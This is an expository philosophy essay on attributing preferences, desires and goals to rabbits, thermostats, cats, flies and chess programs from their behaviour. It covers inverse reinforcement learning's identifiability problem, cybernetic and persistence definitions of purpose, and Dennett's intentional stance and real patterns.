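# Attributing preferences to a system by its actions: the interpretive account of desire and its limits

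## Preferences, goals and what behaviour can show

People explain behaviour by attributing wants to each other, to animals, to firms and governments, and lately to chatbots. Philosophers ask when such explanations are true and how far anyone can establish them by observing behaviour. Economists face the same problem when they infer consumers' wants from their purchases, and ethicists face it when they ask whose wants should count.

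If a rabbit sees a fox and runs into its burrow, almost anyone would say it ran there because it wanted to be safe and believed the burrow was safe. That explanation fits everything the rabbit did, but other explanations fit too.

On the deflationary reading, a system wanted nothing beyond the action it took. A rabbit that escaped down a hole, for example, may have wanted only to push off with its hind legs, swerve left at the bramble and go down that hole, without caring whether it escaped. Philosophers find this reading harder to rule out than it looks.

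The rabbit may also have wanted to be caught and run to its burrow because it wrongly believed that this would get it eaten. A film of the chase would look exactly the same, so the objection to this explanation has to be that it is implausible.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, give constructions that match all these readings. They study inverse reinforcement learning, the attempt to have a machine infer what people value from how they behave. They start from the agent's policy, π, the rule that assigns an action to every situation, including those that never arise. The rabbit's policy covers what it would do if a flood had filled the burrow. They then split the agent into a reward function R, which scores every action in every situation, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy, so that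 p(R) = π. An observer can at best learn π and has to guess R and p.

The ordinary reading of the rabbit pairs a reward for safety with a fairly competent planner. The deflationary reading assigns a reward of 1 to whatever action the policy prescribes in a situation and 0 to any other action, and adds a planner that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward. This pair produces the same policy. The reading in which the rabbit wanted to be caught reverses the sign of the reward and also reverses the planner, so that it treats every reward function as its negative. The two minus signs cancel, and (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π. These pairs agree in every situation the rabbit could face, so a longer film would not show which one is correct. Armstrong and Mindermann also include a pair in which the reward is zero everywhere and the planner ignores it, which means the rabbit could run without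 wanting anything.

### The terms

A preference is a subject's ranking of one option or outcome above another, such as a rabbit's preference for the burrow over the open field. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* describes it as a subjective comparative evaluation. It is subjective because it belongs to an agent, whether an individual or a group, and so differs from the claim that one thing is simply better than another. Logicians write A ≻ B for "A is preferred to B" and treat it as part of the meaning of strict preference that nobody can prefer A to B and B to A at the same time.

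A desire is a state of wanting something to be so, which the world can satisfy or frustrate and which helps to explain action. Nora, for example, puts the kettle on because she wants tea. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) uses Nora to show that even a plain desire has fairly exact conditions of satisfaction. She wants to drink tea soon, so owning a cup of tea that she never drinks would not satisfy her desire, and drinking one years from now most likely would not either. The entry makes the parallel claim about an owl that desires a vole.

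The readings of the rabbit all fit its movements, but they differ on what would have frustrated it. If the fox had dug it out of the burrow a minute later, a rabbit that wanted safety would have failed to get what it wanted. A rabbit that wanted only to make those movements would already have succeeded, and one that wanted to be caught would have succeeded then.

A preference compares two things, while a desire can be for one thing alone. Nora may desire both tea and coffee, which leaves open which she prefers. Conversely, a rabbit trapped between a fox and a river may plunge in, showing that it prefers cold water to the fox, without liking anything about cold water. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on preferences reports an old proposal to define "good" as "better than its negation", and one could likewise define desiring something as preferring it to its absence. By that definition,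 though, the trapped rabbit desires to swim, because its alternative to swimming is the fox. Whether it counts as desiring something then depends heavily on the available alternatives. Since choosing always means taking one thing when others were available, choices bear more directly on preferences than on desires.

Behaviour is goal-directed if it tends towards one outcome from many starting points and despite disturbances, whether or not the system wants anything. For example, a thermostat set to 20 degrees brings the room back to that temperature after someone opens a window. Someone makes an as-if attribution if they say that the thermostat "wants" 20 degrees because the description fits, without claiming that it has any wants.

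A disposition is a standing tendency to do something in the right circumstances. In the encyclopedia's example, Janet craves a yellow mango, but there are none in the house and she does not feel like going to the shop. She is not trying to get a mango, but she would if it were more convenient. A policy combines a system's dispositions to act into one rule. The rabbit's policy determines both what it did this morning and what it would have done if the fox had come from the other side.

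A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes, with higher numbers for outcomes ranked higher, such as 2 for the burrow, 1 for the open field and 0 for the fox's jaws. The numbers 10, 9 and −400 would represent the same ranking equally well, because an ordinal utility function only has to satisfy u(A) > u(B) exactly when A ≻ B. Such a function can exist only if the ranking is complete and transitive. Complete means that the ranking covers every pair of outcomes, with ties allowed. Transitive means that if A ranks at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, then A ranks at least as high as C. Economists once used "utility" for a quantity of pleasure, but the modern term doesn't imply any feeling, so one can write a utility function for a thermostat without assuming that it feels warmth.

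### Three questions

Disputes about whether an animal or a machine "really" wants something tend to treat three questions as one: what its behaviour is evidence for, what it is to have a preference, and whether the preference, if there is one, matters morally. Answering one of these leaves the other two largely open.

Behaviour by itself is rarely evidence of a want. In *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, Beck (2024) gives the case of Sam, who eats a whole spoonful of wasabi paste, believing it to be avocado. An observer who doesn't know what Sam believed may conclude that Sam likes wasabi by the spoonful, and will then predict Sam's behaviour badly. Similarly, the rabbit's run is evidence that it wants safety only if we assume it believed the burrow was safe.

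Whether an outcome is evidence of a preference also depends on whether it would have happened anyway. Oesterheld (2015), in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, suggests studying a very odd organism by putting it in different environments and observing what it does to them. If the same quantity increases each time, that is some evidence that the organism favours it. But entropy (roughly, physical disorder) increases in nearly every environment, with or without the organism, so we should not conclude that the organism prefers entropy. Running to the burrow is better evidence of the rabbit's preferences because rabbits do not end up underground by default.

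What makes it true that a rabbit wants to be safe is a different question from how anyone finds out that it does. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, accuse some economists of overlooking this difference. Their main target is a paper by Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, who held that an economic theory has no content beyond what it implies about people's choices. Dietrich and List compare economics to archaeology, where researchers work from old pots, pans and other broken objects, but their theories are about how people lived. Similarly, one can hold that choices are the only evidence available to economists and still think that preferences are mental states that cause those choices. The phrase "revealed preference" itself implies that a choice reveals something other than the choice.

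So one can consistently hold that behaviour is good evidence of desire but does not constitute it. A doctor can diagnose measles from a rash with great confidence, but the disease is a viral infection that the patient had before the rash appeared. Likewise, someone may regard the rabbit's flight as excellent evidence that it wants to be safe, and still hold that the wanting is a further condition of the rabbit that happens to show in its behaviour.

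A rash is a good sign of measles because doctors know that the two go together in human beings. Anyone who treats behaviour as a symptom of desire needs a similar reason to expect the two to go together in the system at hand. For a rabbit, one might point to a nervous system built much like ours. That reason is missing for a thermostat, so the same pattern of behaviour could be strong evidence of desire in one system and weak evidence in another. A person who identifies desire with a pattern of behaviour cannot say this, because on that view two systems with the same pattern have the same desires, whatever they are made of.

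Even if a desire is just a disposition to behave in certain ways, an observer could still get it wrong. If wanting safety means being disposed to seek it across many situations, one dash across a field samples very few of them. We can also treat behaviour as evidence of desire without assuming a hidden fact behind the behaviour. Oesterheld treats a utility function as a hypothesis about an object's "true intentions" and works out how probable each hypothesis is, given the object. But he adds that in a purely physical world the true intentions "do not really exist", because there is only the object.

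Whether a preference matters morally is a separate question. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on preferences, few people hold that satisfying just any preference makes a life go better. Tomasik (2006), in *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism*, asks whether opening the windows on a cold day violates the preference of a thermostat set to 22.5 degrees, and is willing to give that preference an extremely small weight. A critic could agree with him about everything the thermostat does, and even call its setting a preference, but still give it no weight. Their disagreement would be about ethics, so further study of thermostats would not settle it.

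### Four positions on what a desire is

Desires move people to act, give them urges, and bring joy when satisfied and sorrow when frustrated. In *Desire*, Schroeder (2006) describes the dispute as being about which of these belong to the nature of desire and which are only its normal consequences. There are four main positions on what something needs to count as having a desire.

- Behaviour suffices. On the simplest version, to desire something is to have a disposition to act so as to bring it about; a related view in economics, on which preferences are just patterns in choice, is still common there, although Thoma, in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, notes that most philosophers who work on the subject think it misguided.

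- The best interpretation settles the matter. A creature has a desire if the best overall interpretation of its behaviour and circumstances assigns it that desire, as Donald Davidson held, and Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", the practice of predicting a system by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, belongs to the same family.

- An inner state of the right kind is needed. A desire is then an internal state that does a particular job, such as joining with beliefs to produce action or driving learning from reward, so that two systems could behave alike while only one of them wanted anything. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, look for something of the sort when they examine the internal representations of language models alongside their dispositions to act.

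- Conscious feeling is needed. Galen Strawson, who defends this view, ties desire to dispositions to feel pleasure and displeasure. He accepts that a being which could feel but had no capacity to act might still have desires.

Some of these camps may be using the same name for different things. In *Pleasure and Desire*, Carruthers argues that affective desires, the kind bound up with pleasure, are quite distinct from goal states, and that many philosophers conflate the two. If he is right, the rabbit could have had the burrow as its goal and a separate, felt aversion to the fox. Evidence for one would then not automatically be evidence for the other.

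## When a system counts as pursuing a goal

If Carruthers is right, a system could have a goal without feeling anything about it. In the 1940s a group of scientists went further and tried to define goals without mentioning the mind. During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow worked on a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The project failed, but Pickering writes in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that it led Wiener to think about purpose in terms of systems that act to close a gap.

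### Purpose as the correction of error

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) proposed to study objects purely from the outside, by what goes into them and what comes out. They counted any change in an object relative to its surroundings as behaviour, and called the behaviour active if the object itself supplies the energy. Active behaviour is purposeful, on their definition, if one may interpret it as aimed at an end state in which the object stands in "a definite correlation" with another object or event, in position or in timing. A torpedo that hits a ship, for example, has reached a definite position relative to the ship.

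They admitted that "may be interpreted" is vague, but thought our own voluntary acts show that we need the concept. When someone decides to drink a glass of water, the movements follow without her commanding certain muscles to contract in a certain order. If people choose ends rather than movements in this way, the deflationary reading is usually false of them. But the argument relies on our awareness of our own choices, so it does little to settle what a rabbit or a torpedo is pursuing.

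Rosenblueth and colleagues make their proposal more exact by describing negative feedback, in which the remaining distance from the goal controls the behaviour. If r is the goal value and y(t) the current value, the error is e(t) = r − y(t), and the system acts to shrink it. When a thermostat is set to 20 degrees and the room is at 17, the error is 3 and the heating comes on. At 20 degrees the error is 0 and the heating goes off. A target-seeking torpedo corrects its course in the same way. In positive feedback, which some amplifiers use, the returning signal adds to the input and does not correct the error. Rosenblueth and colleagues deny that a clock or a gun is purposeful in itself, although people use both for their own purposes. A clock has no final condition towards which it moves, and a gun works just as well when fired at random.

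Some apparently purposeful behaviour happens too fast to be corrected. When a snake strikes at a frog, for example, signals from its eyes cannot redirect the strike in time. Rosenblueth and colleagues classed this as purposeful behaviour without feedback, but they also wrote that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback, because some signal from the goal has to direct it at some time. Presumably they counted the snake's first sight of the frog as such a signal. A system with feedback can still miss its goal. A machine that overcorrects swings further each time, much as patients with damage to the cerebellum swing a glass more and more widely on the way to the mouth until the water spills.

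In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, the philosopher Richard Taylor (1950) thought these definitions covered almost everything. He pointed out that a motionless object would exhibit "behaviour" if the things around it moved. He also took "correlation" in its everyday sense, because the paper he was criticising gave it no other. If a clock happened to break down at midnight on 1 January, its hands would have reached a definite correlation with the start of the year, so under these definitions, stopping at that moment would have been its purpose.

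*Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener's reply to a critic, complained that there was little in the original paper "to which he does not emphatically object". Yet they accepted some odd examples of goal-directed systems. Tugby's *Teleology* notes that they cited a weighted roulette wheel and a magnetic compass. The compass is an awkward example because its needle turns under the earth's magnetism, and the first paper had reserved purpose for objects that supply their own energy.

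Taylor's clock is a much weaker objection to the narrower, negative-feedback definition, because no part of the clock measures how far it is from stopping at midnight and corrects for the difference.

### Many routes to one end

The broken clock reached its final position once, by one path, and would have stopped at a different time if its spring had been a little stronger. The philosopher of science Richard Braithwaite proposed a test that excludes such accidents. The encyclopedia article *Teleology* (Beckner, 1967) quotes it as "persistence toward the goal under varying conditions". The system must be able to reach the same end from different starting points or by different routes, which philosophers call plasticity.

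To apply the test, an observer varies the conditions and looks for what stays the same. If the fox comes from the other side of the field, the rabbit no longer swerves left at the bramble, but it still ends up in the burrow. That makes reaching the burrow a better candidate for its goal than swerving. Beckner replies to the objection that nobody can recognise persistence without already knowing the goal. He argues that an observer can guess the goal from behaviour that looks persistent, then check whether the animal adjusts to changed conditions as it would if the guess were right.

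Ernest Nagel, another philosopher of science, also required persistence, meaning that the system must compensate for anything that would throw it off course. He described a system by the states of its parts and supposed that it starts in a goal state G. A "primary variation" is a change in one part that would take the system out of G if the other parts stayed as they were. The system is goal-directed towards G if, after a primary variation, the other parts change so as to keep it in G or bring it back. Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, gives the example of mammals' blood, which is always about 90 per cent water. After the animal drinks, its kidneys remove water faster and its muscles release less of it. On Nagel's view, a system is more goal-directed the wider the range of variations it can compensate for.

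A ball in a bowl also passes this test. It rolls to the bottom from any point on the side, and if someone nudges it, it rolls back. Beckner mentions a similar objection about rivers, which get around every obstacle on their way to the sea. To exclude such cases, Nagel added that the variables controlling the system must be independent of each other. His example was the Watt governor, a device on a steam engine whose arms spread as the engine speeds up, reducing the steam supply. If someone disconnects the governor, any engine speed is compatible with any spread of the arms, so the linkage is needed to coordinate them. With the ball, the laws of motion and the distance it has moved are enough to determine the force that pushes it back.

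Bedau shows how hard it is to state this condition so that it excludes systems that don't pursue goals. If it only requires two independent variables, a pendulum hanging from a rubber band satisfies it, because gravity and the local temperature (which changes the band's length) both affect the swing. If it requires two independent restoring forces, a steel pendulum with a magnet under it satisfies it. Nagel eventually said that the balance between disturbance and correction must be due to how the system is put together, as with the governor, and not merely to laws of nature. But the ball's return also depends on how its system is put together, since the ball would not return if the bowl were smashed. Bedau traces these failures to the attempt to define goals without mentioning value.

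| Definition | Thermostat | Ball in a bowl | Homing missile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Negative feedback (Rosenblueth and colleagues) | Passes: the temperature error switches the heating | Fails: it has no sensor and no error signal | Passes: the target's position corrects its course |
| Many routes to one end (Braithwaite) | Passes: it warms a cold room and lets a hot one cool | Passes: it reaches the bottom from any side | Passes: it can approach from many directions |
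| Persistence under disturbance (Nagel) | Passes: it makes up for an open window | Passes, as long as it stays in the bowl | Passes: it turns when the target turns |
| Persistence with independent parts (Nagel) | Passes: without the wiring, sensor and heater vary freely | Fails, unless Bedau's smashed bowl counts | Passes: without its controls, sensor and fins vary freely |

Another option is to accept that the ball is goal-directed. Tugby points out that if goal-directedness comes in degrees, the ball may have very little of it, since it returns to the bottom only when it starts inside the bowl. Nagel resisted this because he thought the label would then apply to nearly every process and so be useless. His worry seems exaggerated if the degrees differ enough, and the ball does meet the definition of goal-directed behaviour used here. But if a ball can be goal-directed, showing that a rabbit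 is goal-directed is far from enough to show that it wants anything.

### The cat at the empty mousehole

A missile that chases a decoy and misses the aircraft was still trying to hit the aircraft, or at least we would say that the aircraft was its target. The definitions so far have trouble with this case because they identify a goal by the system's success in reaching it. Israel Scheffler raised the problem in the 1960s with the example of a cat crouching at a mousehole. *The property of goal-directedness* (Tugby, 2024) examines this example in detail.

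Suppose a cat is crouching at a mouse hole with no mouse in it. The cat has no way to catch a mouse there, so it doesn't meet a definition that requires many routes to the goal. It doesn't meet a definition based on negative feedback either, if the feedback requires signals from the target, because there is no mouse to send them. These definitions therefore imply that the cat isn't waiting for a mouse, which is hard to believe.

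If we drop the requirement that the system ever reaches its goal, the same behaviour can fit several goals. A cat that crouches and catches nothing might have been waiting for a mouse or for a bird. Tugby gives the example of his baby son crying at night while both parents sleep through it. The baby might have wanted milk, play or a cuddle. If a goal is nothing more than a pattern of behaviour, there may be no fact about which of these he wanted, not even one that the parents could never discover.

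The natural repair is to consider what the system would have done in other circumstances. The cat would have chased a mouse if one had appeared, and perhaps that makes a mouse its goal. Scheffler had already noticed that the cat would also go after a bowl of cream if one appeared, although it was not crouching there for cream. So even with a complete list of what the cat would pursue, we couldn't tell which item it is waiting for. A defender could add conditionals about what would make the cat leave. It would presumably leave if the smell of mice vanished but stay if the cream in the kitchen vanished, which connects the crouching with mice in particular.

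Even then, the conditionals can be false while the goal is present. In one of Tugby's cases, a cat is waiting for a mouse, but if one appeared, the cat's owner would immediately offer it salmon and it would lose interest in the mouse. The cat has the goal of catching a mouse, even though it would not catch one if one appeared. Adding "provided its goal did not change" would fix the example, but it would use the word "goal" to define a goal. Adding "provided nothing prevented it" comes close to saying that the cat would catch the mouse unless something happened so that it didn't. Tugby suspects that the explanation runs the other way, and that the cat would chase a mouse because it has that goal. His cases show that an exact definition is difficult. They are a much weaker objection to the everyday practice of treating what an animal would do as evidence of its goal, because good evidence need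 not be infallible.

Fred Adams proposed another repair, that a goal-directed system contains an internal representation of its goal. In a thermostat, this might be the position of the dial. The proposal explains how a system can have a goal it fails to reach, since the dial stays at 20 even if the boiler has broken down and the room never warms up. Critics find it absurd to say that a thermostat represents anything, except to the people who read it. The proposal is more plausible for the cat, whose brain might well carry information about mice. Accepting it, however, means no longer defining goals by outward behaviour alone.

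A system's goal might also depend on its past. On this view, the goal is whatever outcome explains, through natural selection or learning, why the system behaves as it does. A cat crouches at a mouse hole because crouching helped its ancestors catch mice, or has helped it catch them before, so catching mice is the goal even when the hole is empty. The philosopher Ralph Barton Perry suggested something similar about learning in 1918. An animal that tries one movement after another until something works selects the successful movement because it works, and Perry thought we can properly speak of means and ends only when this happens.

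This solves both of Scheffler's problems in the ordinary case, because the cat's past encounters with mice can determine its goal when no mouse is present. But it also means that a goal no longer depends only on what the system is like now. If an accident produced an exact copy of the cat, the copy would crouch at the same holes and chase the same mice, but it would have no goals until it had learned something. Tugby reports that theorists in Nagel's tradition reject this, because they think a system that arose by accident could still be goal-directed. The account also implies that an observer who knew everything about the copy's present behaviour and brain could not tell whether it had a goal without finding out where it came from.

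Past success can be ambiguous too. Crouching helped the ancestral cats get mice, food and eventually kittens, and the history alone doesn't determine which of these is the goal. Some goals have never been achieved. Tugby mentions scientists who search for a chemical element that does not exist. A historical account can at most appeal to the fact that their search methods once worked for other things.

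Rosenblueth and Wiener objected to using the designer's intentions, in place of natural selection, to determine a machine's goal. They argued that a weapon could turn out to pursue victims its designer never meant it to kill, and that it would be strange to insist its goal was still the intended one. Using the designer's intentions also explains the machine's goal by a person's goal, which leaves the person's goal unexplained.

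### Whether flies decide and neurons prefer

Biologists often attribute goals to cells, plants and genes. In *Goal attributions in biology*, Okasha asks whether such statements are literally true, reflect a bias that science should get rid of, or are a useful way of thinking. In *Pieces of Mind* (2018), the philosopher Carrie Figdor argues that when scientists write that fruit flies "decide" or that neurons "prefer" something, these psychological words mean the same thing as when we apply them to people, and the statements can be literally true.

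Figdor's argument starts from the models that scientists use. We learned the word "decide" from human beings, so human decisions became the standard for what counts as a decision. Once scientists find that a mathematical model of how people decide also fits other creatures, Figdor thinks they have reason to use the model as the standard instead. Similarly, physicists did not need a special metaphorical sense of "mass" to apply the word to planets.

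The drift-diffusion model is one of her main examples. Psychologists developed it to explain how quickly and accurately people choose between two options when the evidence is noisy. The model treats the evidence as a quantity x that starts at 0 and changes according to dx = v dt + s dW, where v is the average rate at which x moves towards the correct option, s is the amount of noise and dW is a small random step. The subject chooses when x reaches +a (the correct option) or −a (the wrong one). The chance of an error is 1/(1 + exp(2av/s²)). A harder choice has a smaller v, so the model predicts a slower response and a higher chance of error. A larger a represents more caution and makes choices slower but more accurate.

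Experimenters have trained fruit flies to avoid one concentration of an odour and then let them choose between it and another. The flies took longer and made more mistakes when the two concentrations were closer together, as people do with hard comparisons. According to Figdor, if this pattern is a reason to say a person was deciding, it is just as much a reason to say the fly was.

Some of her critics think the words are metaphors. A botanist who says that a plant "decides" when to flower may only mean that day length and temperature jointly trigger flowering, and could drop the word without losing any of the science. The neuroscientist Max Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker have objected more strongly to talk of brains and neurons deciding things. They say that people and animals decide, and that saying this of their parts makes no more sense than saying that a person's legs go for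 a walk.

Others accept the words in a weaker sense. When neuroscientists say that a cell in the visual system "prefers" vertical lines, they mean that it fires fastest when the eye is shown one. This is a real and measurable ordering of stimuli, but the cell does not choose among the lines and is not frustrated when there are no vertical ones. Its "preference" lacks most of what makes human preferences interesting. Dennett is also willing to credit simple systems with reduced versions of mental states.

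The drift-diffusion equation also describes a speck of dust that drifts along a channel until it touches one wall or the other, and nobody thinks the speck has decided anything. A literalist can reply that in the model of the fly, x is defined as evidence about an odour. That seems right, but the claim that the fly decides then rests on what its nervous system does with the odour rather than on the shared equation.

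Some people would count the speck as pursuing a goal. An essay on the website Reducing Suffering quotes the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel as saying that Figdor's picture challenges the common-sense division of the world into things with minds and things without. The essay goes further and describes a metal ball as taking in the forces that act on it, integrating them, and moving in response. We can describe a ball that way, but doing so adds nothing to the calculation of the net force. The drift-diffusion model, by contrast, reveals something about the fly that we would not have guessed from watching it.

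Even if Figdor is right about "decide", it would take a further argument to show that a fly has desires. The model describes how a fly settles on one odour, but not what the fly wanted from the odour or what would have satisfied it.

### The fox and the rabbit

A dispute on the blog of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence and rationality, shows how easily people move from one claim about an animal's mind to another. A reader, Tim Tyler, had suggested that a fox and a rabbit disagree when they meet, because the rabbit believes it ought to be eating grass, while the fox believes the rabbit ought to be in the fox's stomach. In *Hot Air Doesn’t Disagree*, Yudkowsky answered that by this reasoning hot air disagrees with us about whether to fall. The rabbit has no views about what anyone should do and no inner process that weighs moral arguments, so its eating grass is no evidence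 that eating grass is right.

His denial concerns moral belief. In the same post he says that foxes try to eat rabbits and that rabbits try to escape, which is the ordinary language of goals, and nothing in his argument shows that the rabbit doesn't want to get away. He blurs this point by comparing the rabbit's eating grass to a rock rolling downhill. The rock would stop in a hollow dug halfway down, but a rabbit that finds its way blocked will usually try another way.

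One commenter objected that rabbits, unlike rocks, "search for plans" they could carry out and choose ones that satisfy their sense of what is good. The commenter concluded that rabbits have the essentials of "should", even though arguments can't persuade them. A single dash to the burrow would not establish this, since it could be a fixed reaction to foxes. The commenter's better evidence is that training can lead an animal to choose differently in the same situation, which a rock never does.

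Another reader found this forceful but wrong, objecting that there is more to morality than a planning algorithm. That objection doesn't affect the observation about planning, because a rabbit could compare two ways home and take the one that keeps it further from the fox without having an opinion about whether foxes ought to eat rabbits. Tyler later explained that the arguing was never meant quite literally, and that the point was how agents with different goals come into conflict over resources. Another commenter noted that the fox and the rabbit do conflict in that sense, because at most one of them can achieve its goal, whereas a falling rock does nothing to stop hot air from rising.

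## Desire as what the best interpretation assigns

On the interpretive account, a creature has the desires that the best interpretation of its actions assigns to it. That interpretation assigns beliefs and desires together, to make sense of everything the creature does. For example, a cat crouching at an empty mouse hole catches nothing, but its crouching makes sense if it wants a mouse and thinks there is one inside. The account's main defenders, the American philosophers Daniel Dennett, Donald Davidson and David Lewis, differed over what makes one interpretation better than another.

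### Predicting a system by what it ought to want

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, contrasts two views of belief. On the first, having a belief is like having a virus, in that there is a fact about the person's insides and other people can make good guesses at it. On the second, it is like having style, and whether someone has it depends partly on the interests of the person asking. Dennett draws on both views. He argues that belief is objective, but that an observer can detect it only by using a certain strategy for predicting behaviour, which assigns desires as well as beliefs, and can confirm it only by checking how well the strategy works.

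He distinguishes three strategies, which he calls stances. Someone who takes the physical stance predicts what a thing will do from its physical make-up and the laws of physics. Someone who takes the design stance assumes that the thing will work as its designer meant it to. Almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring by looking at its face, without knowing whether it contains a spring or a battery. That fails if someone has pumped the clock full of liquid helium, and then only physics will help. The third strategy, the intentional stance, has four steps:

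1. Decide to treat the system as a rational agent.
2. Work out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose.
3. Work out what it ought to want, on the same grounds.
4. Predict that it will do whatever best serves those wants if those beliefs are true.

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, applied this to chess programs that had become too complex for even their designers to predict by following the code. Suppose a player has just attacked the program's queen with a pawn. She credits the program with the goals of giving checkmate and keeping its valuable pieces, and with information about the rules and where every piece stands. She then works out the best move and expects the program to retreat its queen or make a bigger threat. This rarely identifies a single move, but it narrows the possibilities a great deal, because only about half a dozen of the many legal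 moves in a typical position have any merit.

If the program leaves its queen where it is, the player will probably first suspect that it has information she overlooked, or that it values an attack more than a queen. She will judge it less rational only if such explanations fail. If the machine does nothing at all, she should check whether it has power.

The second and third steps, assigning beliefs and desires, need rules. For beliefs, Dennett's rule is to assign all the truths that are relevant to the system's interests and available from its experience. A false belief needs a special explanation, which relies mostly on true beliefs. For example, a man who wrongly thinks there is a snake on the barstool correctly believes that he is in a bar and that he seems to see a snake. For desires, the observer starts with survival, food, comfort, procreation, entertainment and the absence of pain,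 then adds whatever the system believes will help it get them. Bizarre or harmful desires also need a special explanation.

Language makes much more specific desires possible, such as a desire for a two-egg mushroom omelette. It can also make a desire look more exact than it was. Dennett imagines a customer who asks for baked beans and a waiter who asks how many. Any number she gives will be partly a response to the question, so a precise request is rather weak evidence that the speaker wanted something that precise beforehand.

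The word "ought" is important in these rules. A man standing under a tree may be there because he believes it is raining, but only if he wants to stay dry. His standing there is evidence that he wants to stay dry only if he believes the tree will shelter him. Behaviour alone doesn't break this circle, so Dennett assumes that people generally have the beliefs and desires that suit their circumstances. For an unfamiliar creature on another planet, he would start from what it needs to survive and reproduce, and assume that natural selection has made its responses roughly appropriate.

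Dennett's claims for the strategy grew much bolder over the decade. In 1971 he attributed beliefs only in an as-if sense, holding that it makes no difference whether one calls what the chess program has "beliefs" or "belief-analogues", because the predictions are the same. By 1981 he held that any system whose behaviour the strategy reliably predicts is a believer "in the fullest sense of the word". Whether this is credible depends on which systems it counts as believers.

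### The lectern

Dennett himself gave the obvious counterexample in a lecture. One can describe the lectern in the room as a rational agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. A rational agent with that belief and desire would stay put, as the lectern does. If fitting such a description is enough to make the lectern a believer, then everything is a believer.

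Dennett denies that a lectern wants to stay where it is, because describing it that way lets us predict nothing we did not already know. We knew it would stay there, and we made up a belief and a desire to match. In his example of a mouse, the description does help us predict. If a mouse can see a cat waiting at one hole and cheese at another, we expect it to go to the cheese, and if someone swapped the two, we would expect it to go to the other hole. One belief-desire story covers both cases. The lectern's story doesn't extend to new cases, because if two porters carry the lectern away, it neither resists nor tries to return, and we have to invent a new desire for it.

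But people differ in what they already know, and someone who had never seen furniture might learn something from the story about the lectern. A better test is to compare the story with its rivals. "It stays where it is until someone moves it" is shorter and better predicts what happens when porters come to move the lectern. Other researchers have since tried to make such comparisons exact by measuring how simple an interpretation is and how well it predicts behavior.

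The thermostat is a harder case because it responds to changes. Dennett counts it as the lowest kind of intentional system, with perhaps half a dozen beliefs and fewer desires, but he admits that even this credits it with too much. A thermostat has no concept of heat. The same control mechanism, connected to a different sensor and output, could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. So we can say at most that it "wants" some quantity or other to be higher or lower.

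Dennett then imagines improving the thermostat. Engineers give it an eye to recognise shivering people, an ear so that it can be told how cold the room is, and enough geography to infer that Winnipeg is cold in December. They also let it choose and buy its own fuel. Each addition leaves fewer other jobs the device could do without being rebuilt, and so fewer things its inner states could be about. Dennett thinks there is no point at which real belief begins, and that people differ from thermostats only in degree, though the difference is enormous.

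A stricter test would exclude the thermostat. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes attributing wants only where they unify behaviour that nothing else unifies. An animal seeks food in many ways, in response to different sights and smells. Probably no single chemical explanation covers just those cases, but "it wanted food and did what it thought would provide some" does. One simple mechanism explains every time an ordinary thermostat switches on or off, so mentioning a want adds nothing. This test seems closer to how most people would judge these cases, and Dennett could accept it without changing the rest of his view.

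### Are desires real or only useful?

The philosopher Robert Nozick raised a difficulty for Dennett. Martians who were good enough physicists to predict human behaviour particle by particle would not need the intentional stance to predict us, just as an engineer does not need it to predict a thermostat. This seems to imply that we have beliefs only from the point of view of observers as limited as ourselves.

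Dennett replied that the Martians would be missing something. Suppose they watch a stockbroker order 500 shares in General Motors, and predict the exact movements of his fingers as he dials and the exact vibrations of his vocal cords. He, or someone else, could have placed the order with countless other movements, with the same effect on the market. The Martians could presumably calculate the result of each alternative too. But they would still need something to group these movements together and leave others out. The movements are alike in that each is a way of ordering 500 shares.

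Dennett adds a prediction contest between a human and a Martian. Mrs Gardner answers the telephone, repeats that the caller is coming home within the hour with the boss, and asks the caller to bring a bottle of wine. A human who overhears her predicts that a car carrying two people and a bottle will soon pull up. The Martian reaches the same prediction only by calculating every turn and every use of the brakes on the journey. The human's success would look like magic to a Martian who knew nothing of beliefs and desires.

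In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett tried to say exactly what it takes for a pattern to be there. He printed several frames of 900 dots, in which ten black dots alternate with ten white ones, and added random noise, more to some frames than to others. Describing a frame dot by dot takes 900 bits of information. A frame with little noise needs far fewer, because one can describe the regular pattern and then list the exceptions. A pattern is real, on his definition, if some description of the data is shorter than the full list:

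length of the rule + length of the list of exceptions < length of the full list

With enough noise, the list of exceptions becomes so long that the description is no shorter than the frame itself, and the frame no longer has the pattern. Whether a pattern exists doesn't depend on anyone having found the shorter description.

Dennett's next example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off. A cell with exactly three neighbours on will be on at the next moment, a cell with exactly two stays as it is, and any other cell will be off. In principle, trillions of these cells could be arranged into a computer that plays chess. An observer could then predict the grid by applying the rule to every cell, or by working out the computer's best move and assuming it will play it. The first method would never fail. The second is riskier, since the program may play badly or stray cells may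 drift in and wreck it, but it takes vastly less work. Dennett thinks we save about as much work when we predict that a person will duck if someone throws a brick at him.

Does this make desires real, or only useful? Dennett compares beliefs to centres of gravity, which are mathematical points that nobody could find by cutting an object open. His "lost sock center", the centre of the smallest sphere around all the socks he has ever lost, is just as well defined but of no use to anyone. If we call centres of gravity real, it is because they help us describe real forces, and he thinks beliefs count as real for much the same reason, a view he calls mild realism. Jerry Fodor held a stronger realism, in which beliefs are real only if the same pattern also appears as structures in the brain. Paul Churchland, at the other end of Dennett's scale, denied that there are any beliefs.

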